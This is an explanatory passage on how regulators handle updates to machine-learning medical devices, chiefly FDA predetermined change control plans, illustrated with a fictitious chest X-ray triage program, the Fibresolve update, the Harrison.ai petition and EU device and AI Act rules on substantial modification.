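The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make each change and whether the update will be manual or automatic. A manual update involves some human action or decision, such as an engineer approving the new version. In an automatic update, software changes the model without that human step, as in a continuously learning model. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but says they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on how far the software may change the model. The guidance gives no standard boundary that would make a continuously learning device acceptable.

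Updates may also be global, where every customer receives the same version, or local, where the model is adapted to a hospital or even a single patient. For local updates, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a difference. Local adaptation could suit the X-ray program, because hospitals have different machines and patients, but a local model may be much harder to test. The example hospital sees only 20 collapsed lungs a month, so it would take 20 months to gather 400 for a test. A manufacturer that pooled films from 20 similar hospitals could gather them in one month.

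In section 515C, Congress required every plan to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA believes that a plan should generally also leave the indications for use unchanged, which describe in more detail the condition and patients the device is meant for. The agency allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the product can work with.

This limit makes sense because evidence that a device is safe and effective always applies to a particular purpose. When the X-ray program is tested for ordering a queue, the tests measure how often it misses a collapsed lung on films that a radiologist will still read. If the program replaced the radiologist, the same miss could leave a patient untreated, and the agreed pass mark would be too low. The FDA similarly says that offering the skin lesion program directly to patients would introduce risks that a plan written for doctors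 did not cover, even if the model stayed the same.

### The modification protocol

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out the changes in the description. It has four parts.

The data management part covers how the manufacturer will collect, label and store new data, and how it will keep test data away from developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep the data up to date as equipment and patients change, and what it will do if it uses the same test set more than once. Reuse is a concern because developers can learn from repeated results even if they never see the test data. If three candidate versions score badly and a fourth scores well, the developers learn something about which changes raise the score, and later versions may do better on that test set without doing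 better on new patients.

In the part on retraining, the manufacturer identifies what it may change, such as how images are prepared, some of the parameters or the network's structure. A change to the structure needs its own justification. The manufacturer also names the triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, evidence of drift or a set date.

The performance evaluation part contains the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If each update lowered the X-ray program's sensitivity by 0.02 and the plan allowed a loss of up to 0.05, every version would pass a comparison with the one before it. The third update would fail the comparison with the original, because its sensitivity would be 0.06 lower than that of version 1.0. The protocol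 should also rule out updates that improve sensitivity but reduce specificity by an unacceptable amount, or the reverse, and should cover high-risk patient groups separately.

The last part covers update procedures: how the new version reaches hospitals, what the manufacturer tells users, and how it monitors safety and performance afterwards. In an appendix, the FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider. Can users read the new labelling before they install an update, or decline the update? Is there a plan to return to the previous version? If old patient data are available, will the manufacturer run the new model on them and tell users about any clinically meaningful differences in the results? A plan can be acceptable without a positive answer to every question, but a hospital would be wise to ask them all before buying.

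The manufacturer also has to show which methods apply to which change. The FDA suggests a traceability table, with a row for each modification and a column for each of the four parts of the protocol. Each cell names a method and the section of the submission that describes it. Several modifications may share a method for collecting data but need different tests. An empty cell would reveal a planned change for which the manufacturer has not explained a step, such as testing.

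### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the plan. It compares the unmodified device with a version that includes each change on its own, and discusses the risks of each change, including unintended bias. It then explains how the protocol controls those risks, how one change affects another, and what the combined effect of all the changes is.

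The last two tasks grow quickly with the number of changes in the plan. A manufacturer with three optional changes could produce seven different modified devices: three with one change, three with two and one with all three. With ten changes, there are 1,023 possible combinations. Most will be harmless, and nobody expects a separate trial of each, but the manufacturer has to give some reason to believe that the combinations are safe. For the X-ray program, a new way of sharpening images and a retrained model might each be safe alone but produce many more false alarms together.

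### A sample entry for the X-ray program

The table shows a possible entry in the fictitious X-ray program's plan. The manufacturer wrote the entry before version 1.0 was on the market and could not name the machines that the hospital would later buy, so it defined the type of machine. A real entry would be much longer, and its numbers would need a clinical and statistical justification.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
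|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the model so that the program can analyse films from further models of X-ray machine |
| Reason | Films from different machines vary in contrast and sharpness, which can cause false alarms |
| Limits | Fixed digital machines that meet the plan's image specification; front-view films of standing adults; no change to the program's purpose or to the radiologist's reading of every film |
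| Type and frequency | Manual and global, at most twice a year |
| Data management | Collect consecutive films from at least five hospitals that supplied no training data. Two radiologists label each test film independently and a third settles disagreements. A separate team keeps the test films from the developers |
| Retraining | Add films from the new machine to the existing training films. Keep the structure of the network. Set the alarm threshold before the final test |
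| Performance evaluation | Run the new version, the current version and version 1.0 on the same films, including at least 400 with a collapsed lung, of which at least 150 come from the new machine |
| Acceptance criteria | Overall sensitivity is at most 0.05 below that of either earlier version, allowing for statistical uncertainty. On films from the new machine, sensitivity is at least 0.80 and specificity at least 0.85, again allowing for uncertainty. Sensitivity is at least 0.80 in women and in men |
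| If the version fails | Record the failure and do not release the version |
| Update procedures | Tell hospitals about the new version and its performance 30 days before release. Add the machine to the list in the instructions. Compare outputs with radiologists' reports for six months. Keep the previous version ready for reinstallation |
| Impact assessment | Main benefit: fewer false alarms on films from the new machine. Main risk: more missed collapsed lungs, especially on films from older machines. Control: tests on films from old and new machines |

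The hospital's new machines are fixed, digital and within the image specification. The manufacturer can release version 1.1 without another 510(k) if it retrains the model as described and the new version meets every criterion.

Now suppose the hospital also wants to use the program with mobile X-ray machines in intensive care, where patients lie in bed. Air in the chest rises, so in these patients it tends to collect at the front of the chest, and the signs on the film differ from those in a standing patient. The entry covers only standing patients and fixed machines. Even if a retrained version found 90% of collapsed lungs on these films, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan, because the FDA never reviewed how the manufacturer would collect and test such films. A missed collapsed lung could be especially dangerous in these patients, so the change would almost certainly need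 a new 510(k). In that submission, the manufacturer could ask the FDA to clear the changed program and authorise a wider plan.

In a nearly opposite example from the FDA, a fictitious program looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious films up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for higher sensitivity and extend it to new X-ray machines without a new submission. The manufacturer then uses the same collection of images to train the model to detect pneumothorax as well, and gets the same sensitivity and specificity as for feeding tubes. Despite these results, the change needs a new submission because the plan doesn't cover pneumothorax.

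A manufacturer can also discover a new ability by accident. In the patient monitor example, the company retrains a model that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions about the future.

### Deciding whether a change fits the plan

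The FDA's flowchart takes the manufacturer through the following steps:

1. Check whether the description of modifications includes the change. If it does not, go to step 4.
2. Check whether the manufacturer made and tested the change by the methods in the protocol, and whether the result met the performance specifications. If not, go to step 4.
3. If the change passes both checks, release it and record the change and the reasoning in the quality management system. No new submission is necessary.
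4. Otherwise, apply the default rule. If the change needs a submission, wait for the FDA's authorisation. If it doesn't, release it and record the reasons.

A change that reaches step 4 from step 1 may turn out to be minor, but one that comes from step 2 will usually need a submission, because a plan is supposed to contain only changes that would have needed one anyway. For example, the manufacturer of the ventilator program retrained the model for a group of patients listed in the plan, but could not use the planned reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer for each test case) and used a different one. The FDA would require a new submission, even though the change itself was in the plan. This is strict but sensible, because a manufacturer that could choose the correct answers after the fact could make almost any model pass.

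If a version fails an acceptance criterion, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing that change. In the final guidance, the FDA limited this to "unresolvable" failures. According to Baumhardt, a manufacturer can resolve some failures and test again. The guidance gives the example of a failure whose cause an investigation shows to be unrelated to the specific aspects of the plan.

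For the X-ray program, a failed test might have used the wrong file of labels. The manufacturer could then correct the file and repeat the test, but it could not repeat the test if the model really did miss too many collapsed lungs. Because the manufacturer investigates its own failure, it has an interest in finding fault with the test rather than the model. If it repeats the test often enough, a version that is slightly too poor may pass by luck. A careful plan would therefore require someone outside the development team to approve any repeat test, and require the manufacturer to keep the results of every attempt.

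The FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. A manufacturer can still decide not to make a planned change, or send the FDA a normal submission for it, without deviating. But if it releases, without new authorisation, a significant change that departs from the plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are legal terms for products that break the rules on how they are made, authorised or labelled. Federal law prohibits shipping such a device across state lines. The FDA can have the products seized or ask a court for an injunction to stop the company from selling them.

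These penalties are serious, but the agency has to discover the deviation first. It doesn't review each update before release, and a hospital that receives version 1.1 can't tell from the software whether the manufacturer followed the protocol. The evidence is in the manufacturer's records, which inspectors may not examine until much later.

### Labelling and public information

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. When the manufacturer makes a planned change, it should update the labelling to describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will hear about the change. A new version also needs a new device identifier.

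The labelling should describe only the version the user has. If the X-ray program's instructions listed a machine the manufacturer planned to add next year, staff might use the program with that machine too early. A manufacturer that claims a change it has not made may also be guilty of misbranding.

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it authorises, and recommends that the summary include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that a new version must reach. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. If the summary for the X-ray program shows that an update may lower sensitivity by up to 0.05, a hospital can check before buying the program whether its own safety case allows for a drop that large.

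### Versions of the plan, and devices that come later

The plan has its own title and version number, separate from the software's. The X-ray program might be at version 1.3 while its plan is still at version 1. The final guidance added a section on version control, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2024). The FDA cites the plan's title and version in the letter that authorises the device, so that an inspector can later establish which rules applied to an update.

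The FDA says a device should have only one authorised version of its plan at a time. To change the plan, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission, because looser acceptance criteria could affect safety as much as a change to the model. The agency asks for a summary of the differences and, if possible, a copy with tracked changes, and says it will focus on the changed parts. A shorter application called a Special 510(k) may be enough to revise an existing plan, but a manufacturer can't use one to establish its first plan, an exclusion Baumhardt calls unfortunate.

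A plan is also authorised for a particular version of the device. In the FDA webinar on the final guidance, agency staff explained that if the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to ask the FDA to authorise the plan again for the changed device. The manufacturer's submission must also summarise the changes already made under the plan, so that the agency can understand how the device now performs. The agency does not intend to reassess those changes.

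Under section 515C, a company that names an updated device as its predicate in a 510(k) submission must compare its own device with the predicate as it stood before any changes made under the plan. For example, if the FDA cleared version 1.0 of an X-ray program with a sensitivity of 0.90, and hospitals now use version 1.3, which reaches 0.94, a rival company with a similar program must compare it with version 1.0.

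This rule stops changes that the FDA has never examined from becoming the standard for other products. It also means the rival could get clearance by matching a version that hospitals no longer use and that performs worse than the current one. If the first manufacturer later obtains a new 510(k) for a device that includes its updates, that device can then serve as a predicate.

### Are the plans too narrow?

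A plan can include only changes the manufacturer foresees, and the FDA will accept only a few specific ones. Critics can fairly object that this excludes many of the changes that matter most. For example, hospitals may adopt a type of scanner that did not exist when the manufacturer wrote the plan, researchers may invent a better kind of network, or correcting an unexpected fault may require a change outside the plan. Some respondents to the FDA's 2023 draft wanted it to allow more types of modification, according to the FDA webinar. The agency says it clarified this part of the final guidance in response, but Baumhardt found little change in what a plan may contain.

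The FDA argues that a plan should not list everything a manufacturer might do. If a plan contains too many changes, or changes to too many aspects of the device, reviewers may find it difficult to decide whether the device would remain safe and effective. This argument is strong because the agency has no new version to examine, so it has to judge whether the planned tests would catch a bad one. It can do that for "retrain the model on films from another fixed digital machine", because the ways such a change might fail are fairly well known, but not for "improve the model by any suitable method". Longer plans also allow more combinations of changes, which is another reason to keep them short.

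A manufacturer does not have to predict each future change exactly. The skin lesion plan, for example, covers phones that have not been designed yet, provided their cameras meet the specification. The FDA also says that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. A manufacturer with large, varied and well-protected test data can therefore ask for more freedom than one with a few hundred films from a single hospital.

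The criticism is right that unexpected changes still go through the ordinary process. A manufacturer is no worse off than it would be without a plan, but patients may wait longer for an improvement. Plans are mainly useful for routine maintenance, such as retraining on recent data or supporting new equipment, and their practical benefit depends on how many manufacturers write and use them. Widening the plans by weakening the requirement for a specific test would be a mistake, because the test replaces the FDA's review.

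### Software outside the FDA's control

None of these rules apply to software that isn't legally a device, such as the advisory software that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes. The FDA issued guidance on this boundary in January 2026. The Act doesn't exclude software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray program remains a device. But it may exclude a program that suggests treatments from a patient's records and shows the doctor the guideline behind each suggestion. If it does, the developer can change the program every week without a submission, a plan or an FDA inspection.

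Models that a hospital builds for its own patients are also largely outside the system. If the example hospital's engineers wrote a program identical to the commercial one, a patient with a collapsed lung would face the same risk, but no regulator would have to authorise any version of the program. The hospital might know its machines and patients better than a manufacturer does, but it might also have fewer test films and nobody independent to check the results.

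The boundary is harder to draw when a company supplies a general model and a hospital completes it. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a petition to the FDA from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about vision language models, which process both images and text. Mosaic asks whether a model is a device if the seller expects each institution to train it further on its own data, and whether it is a finished device or only a component. The answer would affect who has to control later changes. If the hospital's training creates the finished product, a plan written by the supplier might not cover that training, which is the most important step.

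Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The framework would be a middle course between regulating this AI as a commercial device and leaving it unregulated. The three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. It would close only part of the gap, because many hospitals that could build or adapt a model are not academic centres, and it would need an act of Congress.

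## How often advance plans are used, and one update from start to finish

Published counts of PCCPs differ, but all show that most AI devices authorised in the United States have none. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

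*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher share, based on the FDA's public summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 had a recorded plan (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *2025 Year in Review* (2025), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, counts 30 plans among 295 clearances between January and November 2025 (10.2%). Innolitics used AI to identify the devices and warns that it may have missed some. Its *April 2026* (2026) reports three plans among that month's 27 devices.

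The different periods explain only part of the gap. If manufacturers obtained 30 of the 43 plans in 2025, 13 remain for 2023 and 2024 together, fewer than half the number Almarie and colleagues found for 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), a preprint based on FDA data up to April 2026, is also hard to reconcile with their count. It counts 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 Almarie and colleagues found for 2024.

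The most likely cause is how researchers identified a plan. The FDA's database has a yes-or-no field for whether a device has an authorised plan, as in its entry for Fibresolve, a lung diagnostic. A device's public summary may describe its plan at length, in passing or not at all. The database and the summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices, and the researchers had to resolve these by hand. Almarie and colleagues relied on the summaries, so they may have included plans that are not marked as authorised in the database.

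The lower totals are more consistent with each other. They suggest that about one device in 20 had a plan over the three years, and perhaps one in ten in 2025. The number of radiology devices with a plan grew, but they remained a small share of new products. AuntMinnie reports at least 255 radiology AI clearances in 2025, so the 22 with a plan were under 9%.

None of these figures shows how often manufacturers use their plans. A company can hold a plan for years without releasing an update under it, and any update it does release won't appear in the lists of submissions.

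### How much of a plan the public can read

Dabek and colleagues also checked which parts of each plan were public. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans came with a list of modifications, 83% with a modification protocol, 74% with a way of notifying users and 72% with an impact assessment. Among plans with a notification method, 70% relied on the labelling or instructions for use, and 30% on writing to customers directly. A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions after each release could miss the notification.

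These percentages show whether a part appears in public, not whether it is detailed enough to be useful. The radiology preprint scored the documentation on an eight-point scale derived from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. The public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and specified no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The manufacturers may have given the FDA such details in confidence, but a hospital can't use them to plan its own checks.

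### Fibresolve: the device and its plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is one of the few devices for which the public can follow an update in detail. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Telling it apart from more than 200 other lung diseases requires a surgical biopsy in some patients. Fibresolve analyses a chest CT scan and reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists then weigh this result with the patient's history and other tests.

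The FDA authorised version 1 on 12 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*, despite serious reservations. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients whose main goals were a specificity above 80% and a sensitivity non-inferior to that of five experts. The agency disagreed with these goals because both favoured the device. The experts followed strict criteria and seldom diagnosed IPF, so their sensitivity was only 13%, which was easy to match. Their specificity was 96%, but the device only had to beat 80%. The scans were also old, dating from 2005 to 2018. The FDA still saw a "small probable benefit" and required a study on modern scans after the device went on sale.

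IMVARIA then developed version 2 and compared it with version 1. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The FDA (2025) cleared the plan on 7 November 2025, under the number K252041, as an addition to the original device. The agency's summary of its 2024 decision on that device mentions no plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues write, however, that the FDA authorised the plan together with the original device, so an investigator who relied on their paper would date the plan almost two years too early.

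The plan allows IMVARIA to make three kinds of change. It may alter the model's architecture, train the model on new data, or add inputs other than images as long as it keeps the original inputs. The public summary lists age, sex and lung function tests as possible additions. Each new version must be at least non-inferior to the previous one, by the statistical standards of the original test. The summary doesn't give the largest loss that would still count as non-inferior, but the July 2026 paper gives it as ten percentage points.

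### What changed in version 2, and how IMVARIA tested it

Version 1 is a convolutional neural network, which analyses an image through small local filters. Version 2 keeps this network and adds a vision transformer, a model that relates every part of the scan to every other part. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after breathing in fully. The program combines the outputs of both models. If any of the three patient values is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

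Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call this a single modification, although it changes both the architecture and the inputs. They tested only the combination, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

IMVARIA trained the transformer on the same group of patients as version 1. The extra measurements were available for 63% of them. The test used the 300 patients from the original study, who came from two American centres that had supplied no development data. No patient was in both groups, so the model could not have memorised the test patients. But the test set was not new, because the company already knew how version 1 had performed on it.

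The acceptance criteria were a sensitivity above 30%, a specificity above 80%, and a loss of no more than ten percentage points on either measure compared with version 1. The company had set the ten-point margin in its protocol. This margin is generous for sensitivity, because version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF and a ten-point loss would mean finding about eight fewer.

The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The FDA authorised the device for thin-slice scans, which have slices of up to 3 mm.

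| Test group and measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 patients: sensitivity | 41.0% (31.0–51.7) | 44.6% (34.4–55.3) |
| All 300 patients: specificity | 86.6% (81.5–90.5) | 88.0% (83.0–91.7) |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: sensitivity | 55.0% (39.8–69.3) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) |
| 137 patients with thin-slice scans: specificity | 82.5% (73.7–88.8) | 84.5% (76.0–90.4) |

Across all 300 patients, version 2 found three more people with IPF and wrongly flagged three fewer people without it. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. Each version gives one of two answers, so exactly one version was right each time they disagreed. The totals imply that version 2 was right in eight of these cases and version 1 in two.

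Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1, and its specificity was 1.4 points higher, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7. Both intervals are well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better.

The test was slightly easier to pass because it included 29 patients without a lung function measurement. For these patients, version 2 fell back on version 1, so both versions gave identical results by design, which pulled the measured difference towards zero. However, version 2 does not appear to have been worse among the other 271 patients, for whom the published figures imply that sensitivity rose from 38.7% to 42.7% and specificity from 86.2% to 87.8%.

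### What the Fibresolve study leaves unproved

The largest weakness is the age of the scans. The FDA had asked for evidence on modern images because it doubted that results on scans from 2005 to 2018 would carry over. IMVARIA tested version 2 on those scans too, so the doubt also applies to that version. Under a plan like this, weaknesses in the original study can affect every later comparison.

The evidence is also limited for thin-slice scans, the type hospitals are supposed to use with the device. Only 40 of the 137 patients with these scans had IPF. The interval for specificity on these scans extends down to 76%, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 exceeds 80%. The new inputs also didn't help with patients whose lung function was still good, as both versions found only 11.8% of their IPF cases.

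The study measured agreement with earlier diagnoses, not whether patients avoided biopsies or started treatment sooner. The company's chief executive is among the authors, and no independent team has repeated the comparison. The test is still a reasonable check that a modest update did no great harm, and the company could run it without recruiting new patients.

### Do any of these devices update themselves?

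Fibresolve does not. Engineers designed version 2, trained it and tested it as a finished model.

GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 outlines tumours and healthy organs on scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), a blog post from August, reports that the FDA cleared the software with a PCCP and that the company can now "deploy future AI model updates automatically". That phrase could mean that finished versions reach hospitals without a new 510(k), or that the software learns by itself. The post gives no evidence of self-learning, and its warning that hospitals must rely on the developer's internal validation implies that the company tests each version first. "Self-updating" is therefore misleading unless GE HealthCare's plan contains something that the post does not report.

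The FDA is willing in principle to consider automatic updates, but no published study appears to have identified an authorised plan that lets a model learn without a human release step. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against reading a PCCP as blanket permission for autonomous learning. Many public summaries are incomplete, so such a plan could exist unnoticed.

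### Why so few manufacturers have a plan

Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are still unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice, and that the rules were very new. This is a good explanation for 2023 and 2024, because the final guidance came out only in December 2024, but a weaker one for 2026. Sixteen months after the guidance, Innolitics found a plan in only 11% of one month's new devices, although that is a small sample.

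Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so lack of experience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. They consider the low numbers a possible missed opportunity and conclude that the barriers are still unknown.

Some manufacturers may have little to gain from an advance plan. Innolitics puts the median time to clearance in 2025 at 142 days. A company that makes one significant change every two years would avoid a wait of about five months each time, but would first have to design and defend tests for a version that doesn't exist yet. One that retrains every quarter would save far more time. Plans also suit manufacturers that already know what they will change next. IMVARIA probably did, since its plan named the same kinds of input that version 2 uses. If this explanation is right, low uptake is partly a sensible choice. A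 survey of manufacturers could test the explanation.

Other companies want changes that a plan can't cover. Harrison.ai, which sells software that checks a single X-ray for many abnormalities, wanted to add capabilities without filing a new 510(k) each time.

### The petition to skip review

In October 2025, a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt triage software and three other types of software from the 510(k) requirement. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the exemption would have applied only to manufacturers that already had a clearance for a related device. A clearance for triage software, for example, would have allowed an exemption only for other triage software. Instead of making a new submission, the manufacturer would have had to monitor the product after sale, publish information about it and train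 users.

The proposal would have allowed much more than a PCCP does. The manufacturer of the fictitious X-ray program could have used its existing clearance to sell a program that checks brain scans for bleeding, because both are triage software. The FDA would have reviewed neither the new program nor a plan for testing it. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as modifications.

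*Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (Harrison.ai, 2026) argues that American patients wait for tools that doctors elsewhere already use, and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Some manufacturers remove functions to get their products through review, and the FDA doesn't systematically track this. Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in easier market access, but the complaint about lost functions deserves an answer because useful functions that never appear in the FDA's records are hard to count.

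Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. In its refusal, according to AuntMinnie, the FDA argued that a clearance shows that one device met the standard, not that its manufacturer will develop the next one competently. The FDA had examined several years of clearances under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every one of those submissions on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers already had an earlier authorisation. The petition also gave the FDA no way to assess each manufacturer's monitoring plan.

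The agency rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a faulty program. The correct diagnosis may not be known until after the program has misled someone. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Harrison.ai sees the holds as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong tests, while the FDA sees them as a sign that experienced manufacturers still submit inadequate evidence. Harrison.ai would replace some studies in which many radiologists read many cases with tests of the software alone. The holds alone can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show whether the problems would have harmed patients. But they do undermine the petition's central assumption that one clearance is a good reason to trust a manufacturer's next product without review.

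The FDA suggested that manufacturers use PCCPs to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs, as the agency now runs them, don't solve the main problem. The company is right on this narrower point, because adding detection of another disease generally requires a new review even with a PCCP, and Harrison.ai's complaint is about the evidence the FDA demands in that review.

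## Rules for updates in the European Union, Britain, Japan and elsewhere

An FDA-authorised plan has no legal effect outside the United States. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already governs updates to the X-ray program, and from August 2028 the AI Act will add a second test for whether an update needs a new assessment. Japan has had a statutory scheme for advance plans since 2020, two years before the US Congress acted, and Britain has announced that it intends to introduce a similar scheme.

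### How a notified body handles a change

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer submits a planned change to the notified body that assessed the device. The device's class determines how closely the notified body reviews the change.

For class III devices and some implants, the notified body issues a certificate for each device's technical documentation. Annex IX of the regulation requires the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. The notified body decides whether it can add a supplement to the certificate or must carry out a new assessment.

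Diagnostic software is more often in class IIa or IIb. For these classes, the certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system, and the notified body examines the documentation of sample devices. The manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Annex VII requires the notified body to have written procedures and a contract with the manufacturer that specify which changes to a single device's design or intended use the manufacturer must report.

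The X-ray program would probably be in class IIb, so whether the company must report an update depends largely on a private contract. Two companies with similar programs may have agreed to report different things, and a hospital cannot read either contract.

A manufacturer can still show its notified body a list of intended changes in advance, and a careful manufacturer would. But no provision in the regulation gives an accepted list the effect of a PCCP, so the notified body may want to examine each change again when the manufacturer is ready to make it.

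### Why MDCG 2020-3 covers only older certificates

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, publishes guidance on changes called MDCG 2020-3. It gives manufacturers flowcharts for deciding whether a change is "significant", including one for software. A new algorithm or diagnostic feature counts as significant, but correcting a bug generally does not.

MDCG 2020-3 was written for devices that notified bodies certified under older EU directives, before the current regulation. Article 120 of the regulation lets many of those devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended use. The guidance explains what "significant" means in that article. A device that is significantly changed loses its transitional protection and needs a certificate under the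 current regulation.

The flowcharts don't apply to a device that already has such a certificate. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) notes this gap and finds that the regulation leaves changes mainly to notified bodies and quality management systems. A manufacturer may use the flowcharts as a rough guide, but a change that wouldn't end an old certificate's protection could still affect performance enough to need a notified body's attention. Even for older devices, the software chart fits machine learning badly. Retraining the X-ray program gives the same network new parameters, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new algorithm.

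### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body must assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside this category.

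Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market or into use that meets two conditions:

- The provider (the AI Act's term for the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended use for which the system was assessed.

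Those requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider only updates systems that customers already have.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the description to cover the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes.

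The definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. A planned retraining of the X-ray program, a locked model that the manufacturer replaces twice a year, should therefore not count as one. The exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, and it confirms the same result for them.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, as Khan and Saeed point out. Its definition of "substantial" depends on whether a change "affects" compliance, but it doesn't explain when a change does so. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) complain in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that the Act has no clear definition of the term, which is fair in practice. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the subject.

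Until there are agreed standards, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. An unplanned update that raised the X-ray program's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.93 would then need a new assessment. This rule is cautious and easy to apply. The legal text would also support a narrower reading, in which improving the accuracy of a model that was already accurate enough does not affect its compliance. A manufacturer that relied on the narrower reading would be taking a legal risk, which it could avoid most simply by including the retraining in the documentation from the start.

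The Act also covers changes by someone other than the manufacturer. If the hospital made a substantial modification itself, for instance by retraining the program on its own films, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider, with the provider's duties. Under an amendment the EU adopted in July 2026, the original manufacturer would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

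### Where the two laws fail to match

Khan and Saeed observe that the AI Act's term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation. The same update can therefore pass the test in one law and fail the test in the other.

Suppose the manufacturer describes its planned retraining for new X-ray machines in its AI Act documentation. Releasing version 1.1 is then not a substantial modification under that Act. But the device regulation has no exception for planned changes, and version 1.1 could perform differently from version 1.0. The manufacturer may therefore still need its notified body to assess version 1.1 under the device regulation, although the plan avoids a new assessment under the AI Act.

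An update can also matter under the AI Act without affecting diagnostic performance. If an update stopped the program from logging which version had read each X-ray, the model would still find collapsed lungs as well as before, and a notified body looking only at diagnostic performance might have little to object to. But the change would affect compliance with the Act's logging duties and, if unplanned, would be a substantial modification.

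The laws also differ in the assessment a change requires. Under the device regulation, the notified body can often review only the new part. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment and doesn't mention a shorter version. Khan and Saeed sensibly recommend that manufacturers coordinate the two assessments, and for most manufacturers the same notified body would do both. Coordination reduces duplicated work, but the two tests can still produce different results.

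The law firm DLA Piper reports that MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, has criticised "substantial modification" as one of several unclear and duplicative concepts. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but the independent authors largely agree with it on this point.

### Which AI Act duties apply to medical devices, and from when

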